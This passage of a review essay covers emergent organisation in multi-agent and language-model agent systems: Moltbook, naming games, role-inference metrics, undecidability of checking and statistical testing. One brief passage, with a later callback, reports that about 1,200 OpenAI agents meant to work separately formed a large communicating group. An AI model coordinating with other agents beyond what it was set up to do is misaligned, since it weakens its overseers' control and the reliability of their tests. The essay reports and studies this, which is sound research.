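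Ning Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown to validate the method, but gives two incompatible accounts of what followed. Li writes in one passage that human-operated agents returned first because owners had to log their agents in again, and in another that agents on automatic schedules returned first because they didn't need their owners to do this.

The evidence about particular episodes is better. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, almost all on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another. Ning Li also traced six widely reported phenomena, including a religion about crustaceans, to their first posts, and none came from an agent that clearly looked autonomous. These findings fit the conclusion of *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) that the site is a hybrid of people and AI rather than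 a fully self-organising society.

Moltbook gave its agents a place to meet, whereas about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to work separately but formed a large communicating group in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

### Whether agents imitate or adapt

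Language models were trained on text about villages, social conventions and internet forums, so they may be reproducing what that text describes. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the naming game. They gave 14 models the game's rules and asked what it resembled, what a player should do after a success and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code removed an agent's other words after a match, which made later matches on the same word more likely.

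In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that training text gives agents no basis for choosing one letter over another, because all letters are equally good. When they asked models about the game, every answer described a game against a single opponent, so the agents were probably not following a script for whole populations. Such a script also wouldn't explain why a committed minority could overturn a settled convention. They added that the rule in the code is standard in naming games and acts only on pairs, so it can't explain how pairs that first agree on different letters later come to share one.

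The two sides are partly explaining different things, because imitation can explain how each agent plays without explaining which convention the population reaches. The agents probably did get their way of playing from training. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. But these habits alone don't produce a shared letter. If an agent that played Q meets one that played M and both switch, they exchange letters and are no closer to agreement. Agreement must also depend on the few times agents break these habits, on how they weigh several past games, and on which agents happen to meet.

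The objection is stronger against *Project Sid*, because a model trained on text about villages will readily produce farmers and blacksmiths. The villages with artistic and military goals likewise produced the curators and scouts one would expect. The report acknowledges that agents trained on human knowledge can't show how democracy or money would arise from nothing. Yet agents without the social-awareness module presumably had the same training and still failed to specialise. Training may have supplied the list of occupations, but which agent took which one depended on what the others were doing.

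Agents on Moltbook could also copy the site's own text. Many posts referred to "my human", a phrase from a topic suggested in the site's instructions. Ning Li found the phrase in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown and 4.4% afterwards.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models with an invented game that none has encountered. They argue that a model could recognise the structure of a familiar situation even if it were described in new words. In a village, researchers could instead change which work is useful, to see whether agents adapt or imitate a typical village. If food appeared without any farming, some agents would still become farmers if they were imitating, but they would find other work if they were adapting.

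Another experiment would replace the summaries of what an agent's neighbours are doing with equally natural summaries from a different village. If the village still divided its work as well as before, the agents could not have been adapting to one another, but if several agents took the same job while other jobs went undone, they had been adapting. This would be a better test than removing the social-awareness module, which changes both how much text an agent reads and whether the text is true.

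Neither experiment would show where the agents' ideas came from. To find out, researchers would have to control the training data, for example by training two otherwise similar models and leaving accounts of the institution out of one model's training text.

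## Measuring the organisation that agents have formed

An observer has to establish that a team has an organisation before asking where it came from. People readily find roles in any record of several agents at work, and their tools can make this worse. A clustering program sorts agents into groups whether or not the groups mean anything. GPT-4o assigned an occupation to every set of goals it was given from the Minecraft villages, and Dochkina's count of roles grew with each new name an agent used.

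Chance can also produce what looks like a role. Suppose five couriers are equally likely to leave the depot first each morning. Over ten mornings, each leaves first twice on average, but the probability that at least one of them does so four times or more is about 57%. An observer could easily take that courier for the leader. The simplest check is to watch for another ten mornings. If the first result was luck, the same courier has only a 12% chance of again leaving first at least four times.

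Stable behaviour is a minimum requirement for saying that agents have divided the work. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) measured stability in routers, programs that send each question to one of several language models, by counting how often a reworded question reached the same model as the original. With 11 models to choose from, a router that was itself a language model did this for about 60% of reworded questions. But a router that sends every question to one model would score 100%, so stability alone doesn't show that the models divide the work.

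The agents' roles must also complement one another. If a role is real, an observer should be able to predict what happens when two agents swap places or one leaves. Most measures cover only some of this evidence.

### Inferring roles and goals from behaviour

*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) connects the MOISE+ model with reinforcement learning. The resulting framework, MOISE+MARL, can describe the organisation of agents that have learned and can also steer agents towards a specification while they learn.

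The descriptive part works from histories, which record what each agent observed and did during test runs. It builds up an organisation in stages:

1. It looks for the longest sequence that a set of histories has in common. A clustering program groups histories by these sequences, and each group becomes a role.
2. It maps how the team's joint observation, meaning everything the agents perceive at one moment, changes during successful runs. It groups similar paths and picks out observations that the agents commonly reach on the way to success. These become goals.
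3. It combines goals that the same agents achieve into missions. If the agents in a role pursue only one mission's goals, the method infers an obligation. If they may pursue other goals too, it infers a permission.

For example, courier C's history might be "scan, load, cross the bridge, deliver, refuel" and D's might be "load, cross the bridge, deliver, wait". The shared sequence "load, cross the bridge, deliver" would define their role. If all the couriers are back at the depot with empty vans at some point on every successful day, the method could infer that state as a goal.

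Organisational fit is the sum of a structural score and a functional score. The structural score compares each agent's actual sequence with the sequence of its inferred role, and the functional score compares the team's joint observations with the inferred goals. Smaller gaps give a higher score. The paper explains the method informally, and the details of the calculation are in the published code.

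The method infers roles from the agents' behaviour, so fit measures how regular that behaviour is, not whether it follows the designer's plan. A separate consistency score measures how closely the inferred organisation matches the specification. A team with high fit and low consistency would be a good candidate for an organisation that nobody specified. Soulé and colleagues report consistency only for teams they trained to follow a specification, and it ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

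Fit also depends on how finely the clustering program divides the histories. If every history formed its own role, no gap would remain, so the structural fit would be perfect even if the team had no organisation. Soulé and colleagues set the clustering by hand and recommend that users inspect the results and remove spurious roles and goals. These manual choices make it hard to compare scores from different analysts.

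*A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by the same group, which compared histories with sequences whose roles were already known. It could recognise a leader from the orders that agent sent, but only because a designer had already linked such orders to leadership. The newer method does not need sequences with known roles, so it could find a role nobody had thought of. However, it does not infer links between roles. If D and E habitually followed C, it might place C in a separate role but would not record that C leads them.

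### Steering agents towards a specification

To steer agents, the designer first assigns each one a role and then defines three kinds of guide:

- An action guide lists the actions that the role allows, given the agent's history and current observation.
- A penalty reduces the reward when the agent takes an action outside this list.
- A bonus increases the reward when the agent's history contains a sequence that marks progress towards a goal.

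Designers can write these sequences as patterns, such as "load a parcel, then wait at most twice", instead of listing every possible history.

Constraint hardness, a number from 0 to 1, determines how strictly the action guide applies. It is the probability, at each step, that the agent must choose an allowed action. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action. With a hardness of 0.8, a courier could therefore break the ban on swapping parcels in about one step out of five, while with a hardness of 1 it never could. In the terms of the first section, a hardness of 1 regiments a rule and lower values only enforce it.

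The reward R that the environment provides becomes

R′ = R + Σ bonus(m) / (1 − p + ε) + penalty

The sum covers the missions that apply at that moment. For each mission m, p is 1 if the role obliges the agent to take it on and 0 if the role permits it. The penalty is a negative number whose weight also depends on the hardness. A small positive number, ε, prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.1, a bonus of 10 becomes 100 for an obligatory mission and about 9 for an optional one.

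### Four environments with and without a specification

Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulations. In the first, predators cooperated to catch prey, and in the second, a chef, an assistant and a server ran an Overcooked kitchen. The other two simulated a warehouse, with transporters and inventory managers, and the defence of a computer network against attacks. In each simulation, they used four learning algorithms to train agents without a specification and kept the algorithm whose agents earned the most reward. They then used that algorithm to train new agents with a specification and a hardness of 1.

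| Environment | Specification | Reward | Spread of reward (standard deviation) | Violations | Organisational fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | No | 200.1 | 21.5 | 12.3% | 0.43 |
| Predators and prey | Yes | 245.8 | 15.2 | 0% | 0.87 |
| Overcooked | No | 348.2 | 15.6 | 7.1% | 0.48 |
| Overcooked | Yes | 391.2 | 10.4 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Warehouse | No | 257.4 | 18.9 | 7.8% | 0.50 |
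| Warehouse | Yes | 307.1 | 13.8 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Network defence | No | 162.4 | 17.3 | 12.2% | 0.45 |
| Network defence | Yes | 188.9 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.83 |

Fit rose by 0.44, from 0.43 to 0.87, which roughly doubled the score. The paper incorrectly describes this as a 44% increase. Fit rose by a similar amount in the other environments.

Agents with a hardness of 1 cannot choose a forbidden action, so the absence of violations isn't a finding about learning. Testing agents with a hardness of 0 would show whether penalties and bonuses are enough to make them obey. For that setting in Overcooked, Soulé and colleagues report a violation rate of 7.1%, the same as without a specification. Either the incentives did not affect violations or both figures come from the same run.

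Reward rose by 12% to 23%, which is a real improvement if the totals exclude the bonuses for reaching goals. The improvement may reflect the designers' knowledge of the tasks more than the effect of organisation in general. Agents given roles but no goals earned 348.9 in Overcooked, almost exactly what agents earned with no specification. In the three environments where the researchers tested this version, roles alone produced less than half of the rise in reward and at most 30% of the rise in fit. Most of the benefit therefore came from the goals, which the designers used to show agents which intermediate steps were worth taking.

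Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that they also had the advantage of designing the specifications to cover every observation the agents could make. Within its first week, a real delivery team would probably meet a situation that its rules didn't cover.

These results show that fit rises when designers impose regular behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that the measure can detect an organisation that agents formed by themselves. The teams without a specification scored 0.43 to 0.50, but one can't tell whether this indicates a loose organisation or none, because there is no score for agents that act at random. It would also be useful to train a team to follow a regular but pointless routine. If that team scored as highly as the chef, assistant and server, a high fit would not be evidence of useful roles.

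### How much the agents differ

Another approach is to measure how differently the agents behave. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, adapted Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to teams of robots. If a share pᵢ of the agents belongs to behavioural group i, the simple social entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 if all agents behave alike and rises as the groups become more numerous and more even in size. Balch used it on simulated soccer teams of four robots that learned by Q-learning. When the whole team was rewarded for each goal, the robots became forwards, goalkeepers and "mid-backs", which always tried to get behind the ball. H is 1.5 when two robots fill one role and one robot fills each of the others. When each robot was rewarded only for its own goals, all four became forwards, and H was 0. The diverse teams beat a fixed opponent by about six goals to four, and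 the uniform teams lost by the same score.

Simple entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are, so Balch also measured the difference between two agents a and b:

D(a, b) = Σ ½ [p(s | a) + p(s | b)] × d(s)

Here, p(s | a) is the share of time agent a spends in situation s, and d(s) is 0 if the two agents would choose the same action in s and 1 otherwise. Two couriers that act differently only in snow have a difference of 0.01 if it snows 1% of the time.

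Hierarchic social entropy combines the two ideas. It groups agents whose differences are at most h, calculates H, and adds up the results as h goes from 0 to 1:

S = ∫ H(h) dh

Suppose A and B differ by 0.1, and C differs from both by 0.6. Below h = 0.1 there are three groups, so H is 1.585. From 0.1 to 0.6, A and B form one group and C another, so H is 0.918. Above 0.6 all three form one group, so H is 0. The total is 0.1 × 1.585 + 0.5 × 0.918, or about 0.62. If C differed from both by only 0.2, the total would be about 0.25.

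Huot and colleagues adapted this measure to language models by comparing which questions each model answers correctly. Adding an exact copy of a model to a group of three lowered the score from 0.654 to 0.607, so a designer can't make a team look more diverse by duplicating its members. In a collection of 112 real models, the score levelled off after about nine models.

*System Neural Diversity* (2023) also reduces the differences between pairs of agents to one number, and acknowledges that this loses a great deal of information. According to Huot and colleagues, that number is the average difference. If four agents form two pairs, with no difference within each pair and a difference of 0.6 between agents from different pairs, the average is 0.4. The average is also 0.4 for four agents that all differ from one another by 0.4, although they form no groups. Hierarchic social entropy distinguishes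 the two teams, but gives the higher score to the one without groups (0.8 compared with 0.6).

Agents can also differ without dividing labour usefully. In a second experiment, Balch's robots collected coloured objects and sorted them into bins. They started with random policies, so their teams were most diverse before training. After training, the more diverse teams generally performed worse, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance. Balch suggests this is because one robot can collect objects alone, whereas soccer requires several players.

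These measures can miss roles too. If all agents share a policy, Balch's measure of the difference between them is zero, even if they act differently because they are in different positions. The identical soldiers in ROMA that took turns drawing fire may be an example. The same problem affects copies of one language model that take on different roles.

### Information that no single agent provides

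A third approach tests whether agents' actions have to be considered together. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Recall the couriers D and E, who earn a reward only if they cover different sides of town. If both choose at random, D's choice alone provides no information about the reward, and neither does E's. Together they determine it completely, which gives 1 bit of information. Such information is synergistic. For two agents, the total divides into four parts:

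I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, as when both couriers have heard the same traffic report. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They acknowledge that the result depends on what counts as a part, which outcome and timescale are studied, and how redundancy is defined.

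Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this idea to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all agents responded the same way, the total tended to swing back and forth past the target, so different responses helped.

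One of Riedl's tests calculated

score = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

where V(t) is the group's error in round t and Xₖ(t) is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when one adds up everything that each guess predicts. Redundant information counts several times in that sum, so the test can miss synergy in a group whose agents also overlap.

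Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions: basic instructions, basic instructions plus a personality, and both of these plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. About 3.5% of the groups had a statistically significant score by themselves, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but when Riedl pooled the groups, the result was highly significant. This can happen if a few groups have extremely strong results or many have moderately strong ones. The test may therefore reveal something about these groups in general, but it would be of little use to a designer assessing one team.

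A second test looked for synergy between pairs of agents and found it in about 32% of groups, but this result depended on the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed straight-line trends over time, only the groups told to think about others failed the test. When Riedl instead removed the pattern that simple, uncoordinated guessing programs would produce, only the groups told to think about others passed.

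The clearest result came from an ordinary statistical model, which tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others. Such differences were more common among agents with personalities, and most common among those told to think about others. But the prompt for this last group also suggested that other agents might have roles, such as guessing higher or lower, and instructed each agent to complement them, so the designer had described part of the organisation in advance. The organisation also didn't clearly help, since the three conditions had similar success rates. Across the whole experiment, synergy was associated with success only when redundancy was also high, which Riedl interprets as a need for both different contributions and a shared aim.

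### Swapping and removing agents

The three approaches would give very different results for some simple invented delivery teams.

| What the couriers do | Organisational fit | Hierarchic social entropy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the same routine | High | Zero | None |
| D always goes north and E always goes south | High | Above zero | None, because nothing varies |
| C varies its route, and D and E take C's route from the day before | Probably low | Above zero | None, because C's route alone predicts theirs |
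| D and E choose sides at random, and C goes out only if they choose the same side | Probably low | Above zero | High |

A test for synergy would fail to detect both the most settled division of labour and the simplest kind of leader. The first team would score high on fit even though its members all play the same role. No single score is enough, so an observer also needs to intervene.

In a swap test, the observer exchanges two agents and checks whether their roles move with them. If C leads D and E, the observer could swap the policies that drive B's and C's vans. If D and E now follow B's van, the leadership depends on C's policy. If they still follow C's van, it depends on the van or its place in the line. Exchanging two copies of the same language model would change nothing, so the observer would have to exchange the texts they have read or their places in the order of turns.

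Riedl did something similar with recorded data. One procedure shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which left the group's total unchanged but broke the connection between an agent and its past guesses. If a score falls after this shuffle, it matters which agent made which guess. Another procedure shuffled short blocks of rounds to test whether timing mattered. Shuffling takes little compute and can be repeated thousands of times, but the agents can't respond to it as they could to a real swap.

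Removing an agent shows its role only by comparison with removing others, because any team loses some labour when it loses a member. Suppose five couriers deliver 100 parcels a day, and removing any one of A, B, D or E reduces this to about 80. If removing C reduces it to 55, C was delivering more than its share or helping the others deliver theirs. The observer can distinguish these explanations by counting the parcels C delivered itself.

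A small effect from removing an agent is harder to interpret. Riedl and Rosas explain that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy can disappear when a single part fails. They cite experiments on language models in which disabling components with much synergistic information harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Removing an agent with an important role from a team may do no lasting harm if another agent can take over. If D starts to lead when C leaves, the role has survived with a new holder, which is the first degree of departure. If nobody leads and deliveries continue as before, C's leadership probably didn't matter much.

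Riedl and Rosas rank evidence, starting with detecting a pattern, then locating it, identifying its causes, and finally controlling and predicting it. Swapping or removing agents can provide the later kinds of evidence, but only if the observer states the expected effect beforehand. Otherwise the observer can easily invent a role for an agent that explains whatever the team does next.

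## What a designer can predict about a system that reorganises itself

A designer has to predict how a system will behave before its agents have formed their organisation, which is harder than predicting the effect of removing or swapping an agent later. Picard and colleagues describe two research communities that take opposite approaches to this problem. One builds systems that adapt as freely as natural ones, but it then needs a way to be sure that the system will reach the desired state and stop changing. The other starts from a specification, so a designer can check the agents' behaviour against it, but no designer can list every useful change of organisation in advance.

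Picard and colleagues treat full adaptation and full checkability as opposite ends of a spectrum. In between are systems where a designer can check only some properties, and systems where a designer can check every property but only under certain assumptions. For example, the designer of the delivery team might be able to prove that no parcel ever has two couriers, but not that every parcel arrives on time. Or the designer might be able to prove on-time delivery as long as no road closes. A system could also move along the spectrum over time. The agents would first organise themselves, and somebody would write down the organisation that worked. The team would then follow and edit this specification, and return to self-organisation when no known organisation suited a new situation.

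### The case for designing the organisation

In the early 2000s, several researchers favoured organisations whose behaviour a designer can check. According to Abbas and colleagues, Dignum, Dignum and Sonenberg argued in 2004 that designed organisations outperform emergent ones among agents, as they do among people. They reasoned that an emergent organisation is less suited to coordinated work towards a goal because nobody can predict its overall behaviour or guide its changes.

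*Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, 2005) makes a similar case for hospitals, the police and government agencies, which need stability and some predictability. One example is the allocation of donated organs across several countries, under rules that change over time and sometimes conflict. The paper doesn't favour a completely rigid plan, however, and criticises methods that leave agents no room to make decisions. *Agents' organizations* (Sichman, Dignum and Castelfranchi, 2005) adds that once the same agents have repeated a pattern several times, a fixed structure can spare them the effort of forming it again.

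The results in earlier sections support only part of this case. Assigned subtasks worked better than free choice in the programming test by Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, but the researchers knew beforehand which subtasks depended on others. In the bug search by Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, nobody could plan the work in that much detail, and teams that could change their chart did far better. In Zhang and colleagues' harder job-sharing test, evolving clusters succeeded where small fixed ones failed. All these teams had a clear goal, so having a goal can't be what makes a designed organisation better. The designer's knowledge of the task seems to matter more.

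Some emergent organisation is predictable. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues could usually tell in advance whether a pair of kitchen agents would specialise. They did not predict everything about the pair, but a designer may not need a complete prediction.

Dignum, Aldewereld and Dignum take a milder view in a paper that Weyns and Müller (2011) included in *Pre-Proceedings of AOSE’2011*. They base the choice of organisation on the field of application. In their guidelines, an emergent organisation suits simple but uncertain settings with local control, while an explicit organisation suits complex, uncertain settings with global control. They call these guidelines a first attempt that needs further evaluation. One difficulty is that in complex settings a designer is least likely to know how the subtasks depend on one another.

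### Why no general check exists

Even a designer who has written a complete specification may be unable to check a system against it. In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), Edmonds and Bryson prove that no program can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. They build on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, which showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

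Suppose that a perfect checker did exist. With all programs and inputs numbered, one could use it to find out whether program x stops on input y:

1. Let m be the larger of x and y.
2. Write a specification for a table with m rows and m columns. Each entry must be 1 if the program with that column number stops on the input with that row number, and 0 if it does not.
3. List all possible tables of this size. There are 2 to the power m² of them (512 if m is 3), and one of them must be correct.
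4. Run the checker on each table until it finds the correct one, and read the entry for x and y.

The checker could be used to solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. A similar argument rules out a program that could turn every achievable specification into working software, because it could be used to produce the correct table.

The second step of the proof assumes that the specification language can express basic arithmetic. Edmonds and Bryson defend this assumption by arguing that almost all realistic applications need arithmetic. The programs in the proof are only finite tables, so all the difficulty comes from the specification.

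They also show that even teams of very simple agents can be hard to predict. Each agent in their example has a few fixed plans and a counter that can grow without limit. At every step, the counter rises by one. The agent may then give units to other agents, and it picks its next plan according to whether a particular agent's counter is at zero. Teams of such agents can perform any computation that a computer can, so no general procedure can determine whether a given team will ever reach a particular plan.

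Edmonds and Bryson overstate this last result. As they word it, no procedure can decide whether a team belongs to any class that includes some teams but not all. But anyone can decide whether a team has exactly three agents by counting them. The theorem they rely on, Rice's theorem, applies to what a program computes, not to how it is built. A designer can therefore still check many facts about a written organisation, such as whether every role has an agent, even when no general procedure can check the team's behaviour.

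### Bounded systems and restricted designs

The proof rules out a method that works in every case, but a designer may still be able to check particular systems. In another paper in Weyns and Müller's collection, Parunak and Brueckner accept the general result but point to special cases where formal analysis helps. For example, if there are many agents and they are thinly spread, a designer may be able to treat them like the particles of a gas and calculate limits on the behaviour of the whole system.

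Another solution is to bound the system. If each agent's counter in Edmonds and Bryson's example can only run from 0 to 9 and each agent has four plans, an agent can be in 40 different states. Five agents then have 40⁵, or about 102 million, joint states. A computer can visit all of them to find out whether the team ever reaches a forbidden one, which is the basic idea of model checking. The specification must also refer only to these states and the steps between them.

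Every real computer has finite memory, so every real system is bounded. In practice, the number of states is the greater obstacle. Twenty of these agents have about 10³² joint states, far too many to check one by one. Learning adds many more, because everything an agent might learn becomes part of its state. The job-sharing agent with three neighbours had to learn 32 values. If each value could take only 100 levels, that agent alone could have 10⁶⁴ possible tables. Freezing the policies after training removes these extra states, but the agents can then no longer learn from new conditions.

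Designers can also keep their systems simple. Wooldridge and Jennings advise using no more than about ten agents and avoiding complicated agents and too much communication. Edmonds and Bryson, who cite this advice, object that such limits exclude the open and changing environments where people most need these systems. Limiting the number of agents also doesn't guarantee that a system can be checked. Edmonds and Bryson's construction needs two agents more than the number of registers in the computing machine it imitates. The halting problem is already unsolvable for machines with two registers, so four agents can be too many for a general check if their counters have no upper limit.

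Recent systems check only certain properties. The code that validates repairs in *MANTA* (2026) checks the written structure of a language-model team but not how the agents will behave in it. With their method's strictest setting, Soulé and colleagues (2025) could guarantee that trained agents would never take a forbidden action. This guarantee holds whatever the agents have learned, so it is stronger than any test. But it covers only single actions, so a courier that never breaks a rule can still deliver every parcel late.

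Edmonds and Bryson's second argument doesn't depend on undecidability. Even a perfect check compares a system only with its specification, and the specification may be wrong or go out of date. If a bank installs a program to detect fraud, criminals will change their methods, partly because of the program. Designers can let agents adapt to such changes, but an agent that can cope with unforeseen situations can usually also behave in unforeseen ways.

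### Outcome, structure, roles and path

Whether a designer can predict a system depends on what the prediction is about. Suppose the delivery team chooses its dispatcher each morning by lot. Each of the five agents draws a whole number from 1 to 10, and whoever draws the highest becomes the dispatcher. If agents tie for the highest number, all five draw again. All five can do the job equally well.

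| What the designer wants to predict | Delivery team | Result from an earlier section |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The parcels go out on time, whoever wins | Amir and colleagues calculated how much specialists would add to a team's reward |
| Structure | One dispatcher and four couriers | Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues predicted whether pairs would specialise |
| Who fills which role | Each agent has a 20% chance of becoming dispatcher | Identical learners can split two roles either way |
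| Path of change | The first draw has a 77% chance of settling the matter | Zhang and Lesser's sensors repeatedly lost performance while their contacts changed |

The designer can be certain of the outcome and the structure without knowing who will be dispatcher. This is enough if the agents are interchangeable. But if E sent the parcels out late on half of its days as dispatcher, the team would be late on 10% of all days, and the designer would have to consider who fills the role.

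The path a system takes as it reorganises can matter even when its final form is certain. If two agents both act as dispatcher during a change, they may send two couriers for one parcel and none for another. Parunak and Brueckner explain that the paths of such systems are especially hard to predict because small differences grow as agents respond to one another. Beyond what they call the prediction horizon, a forecast is essentially random. For example, if an error of 0.1% doubles at every step, it exceeds 100% after ten steps. Measuring the starting point twice as accurately extends the forecast by only one step. The designer may still be able to predict averages or limits for the whole team beyond the horizon, as in the comparison with a gas.

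### How simultaneous adaptation causes oscillation

A system may also never settle, even if each agent follows a sensible rule. Suppose agents D and E each send their jobs to one of two servers. At the end of every minute, each agent switches to the other server if that one was less busy. If both start on server 1, they both switch to server 2, then both switch back, and keep alternating.

| Minute | D uses | E uses | Agents on server 1 | Agents on server 2 |
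|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 1 | Server 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Server 2 | Server 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Server 1 | Server 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agents continue like this indefinitely, so one server is always idle. This happens because both agents respond to the same information at the same time. If D alone could move, it would switch to server 2 after the first minute and stay there, because the two servers would then be equally busy.

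The agents can avoid the problem by taking turns to decide, or by switching only with some probability p. While they share a server, the probability that exactly one of them moves is

2p(1 − p)

When two agents share a crowded server and each independently switches to the other server with probability p, they are most likely to separate if p is 0.5. They then have a 50% chance of separating at each decision and need two decisions on average. If p is 0.9, the chance is only 18% and they need between five and six on average. If p is 1, they never separate because both always switch. An agent that responds more readily to a crowded server would do better alone, but two such agents do worse together. Even when they separate, nobody can predict which agent will end up on which server.

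Riedl's guessing groups had a similar problem when all their members responded in the same way. Zhang and colleagues proved that supervisors eventually stop trading agents, but this rules out such loops only while the supervisors' estimates stay fixed.

The example with two servers has only four states, so checking all of them would quickly find the loop. Tests might miss it if they all started with D and E on different servers, because then neither would ever move. Even a thousand such successful runs would not show what happens when D and E start on the same server.

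### What repeated runs can establish

When a complete check is impossible, a designer can run the system many times. Edmonds and Bryson recommend treating the intended behaviour as a hypothesis. They suggest that developers publish code with testable statements about its behaviour, along with the number of test runs, the significance of the results and the range of conditions covered. Anyone who wanted to use the code under other conditions would then know to test it again.

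Statistics can then put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose that the delivery team completes 300 independent test days without a failure. If the true probability of failure on any day is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The designer can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. A company that ran 1,000 such teams could still have about ten failures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 runs would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

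Statistical model checking applies the same approach to more complicated requirements. The designer writes a precise condition, such as "every parcel arrives within eight hours and there are never two dispatchers on the same day". A program then simulates many days and checks each one against the condition. To estimate the probability of success to within ε, with at most a probability δ of a larger error, it is enough to run

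n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations. For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence, this gives 18,445. The number doesn't depend on how many states the system has, so the method can be used on teams that are far too large for a complete check. In return, the designer gets a probability instead of a proof. The condition must also refer to a limited period, because no finite run can confirm that something will never happen.

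### When the bound stops being valid

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions in which the system will work. Learning agents can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose that the designer trains ten delivery teams, tests each for 30 days and sees no failures in the 300 test days. If a bad organisation can arise during training, the designer has only ten successes in ten trials, and the 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce bad organisations is about 26%. Runs also aren't independent if their agents contact one another, as the OpenAI agents described by Greenblatt (2026) did.

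The designer must also count every training run. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) analysed only their most successful runs, which suits a study of what well-trained agents do but can't show how often training fails. The designer must test the agents together too, because some biases appear only when agents interact, as in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game.

The bound of 1% also holds only while the conditions and the organisation remain as they were in the tests. If the team later adopts a new organisation, the 300 days provide no direct evidence about it. Suppose that the team spends 5% of its days in organisations that nobody has tested. In the worst case it fails on all of those days, and the overall bound rises to about 6%:

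0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

The designer can do better by letting the team reorganise during the tests, under the same range of conditions as in real use. The bound then covers the whole process, including any organisations that form along the way. But it doesn't cover an organisation that forms only in response to an event the tests left out.

More testing alone won't solve this. If 30 conditions can each be present or absent, they form over a billion combinations, and 300 runs can cover only a tiny fraction of them. *The limits of phenomenology* (Bar-Yam, 2015) argues that theory is even more important for complex systems than for simple ones, because of how much information observations can provide, and applies this to the testing of engineered systems. This usefully corrects Edmonds and Bryson's emphasis on experiment, although they too regard the design as a source of hypotheses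 to test. In the example with two servers, a designer who understands why the agents oscillate will know to start some tests with both agents on the same server.

Parunak and Brueckner conclude that designers of self-organising systems need to keep checking them in use, because nobody can foresee all the states the systems may reach. Such checking may require more machinery than the system needs for its work. Agents can organise themselves to meet an objective without representing it, but they may then be unable to report whether they are meeting it.

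## Limits that designers place on reorganisation while the system runs

Designers can fix a few properties of a running system and leave the rest open. Forbidding all structural change would be simpler, but the system could then no longer adapt. *Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) describes traffic signals by Lämmer and colleagues that have no set cycle or order of phases. Each intersection gives a green light to the combination of movements predicted to save the most delay. But it must respect minimum green times and pauses for the junction to clear, and it may not keep a minor road waiting beyond a set limit. In a simulation of 13 intersections in Dresden, these signals reduced vehicle delay by 9% compared with the existing programmes, although the simulation assumed that they could detect every vehicle's position.

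### Rules that agents cannot break and rules that cost them something

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, give the example of a city that can regiment a rule by closing a road or enforce it by penalising the cars that enter. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats such penalties essentially as fines and assumes that their sizes can be compared.

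The choice between regimenting and enforcing a rule affects reorganisation, as the delivery team's ban on swapping parcels shows. The designer could regiment the ban by programming each courier's scanner to reject other couriers' parcels, but then nobody would learn whether swapping helped. The designer could instead enforce it with a fine that matters to the couriers as much as four minutes of driving. If a swap saves ten minutes on a busy day and two on a quiet day, B and D will swap only on busy days. The designer can then see the new arrangement, measure what it saves and decide whether to add it to the specification.

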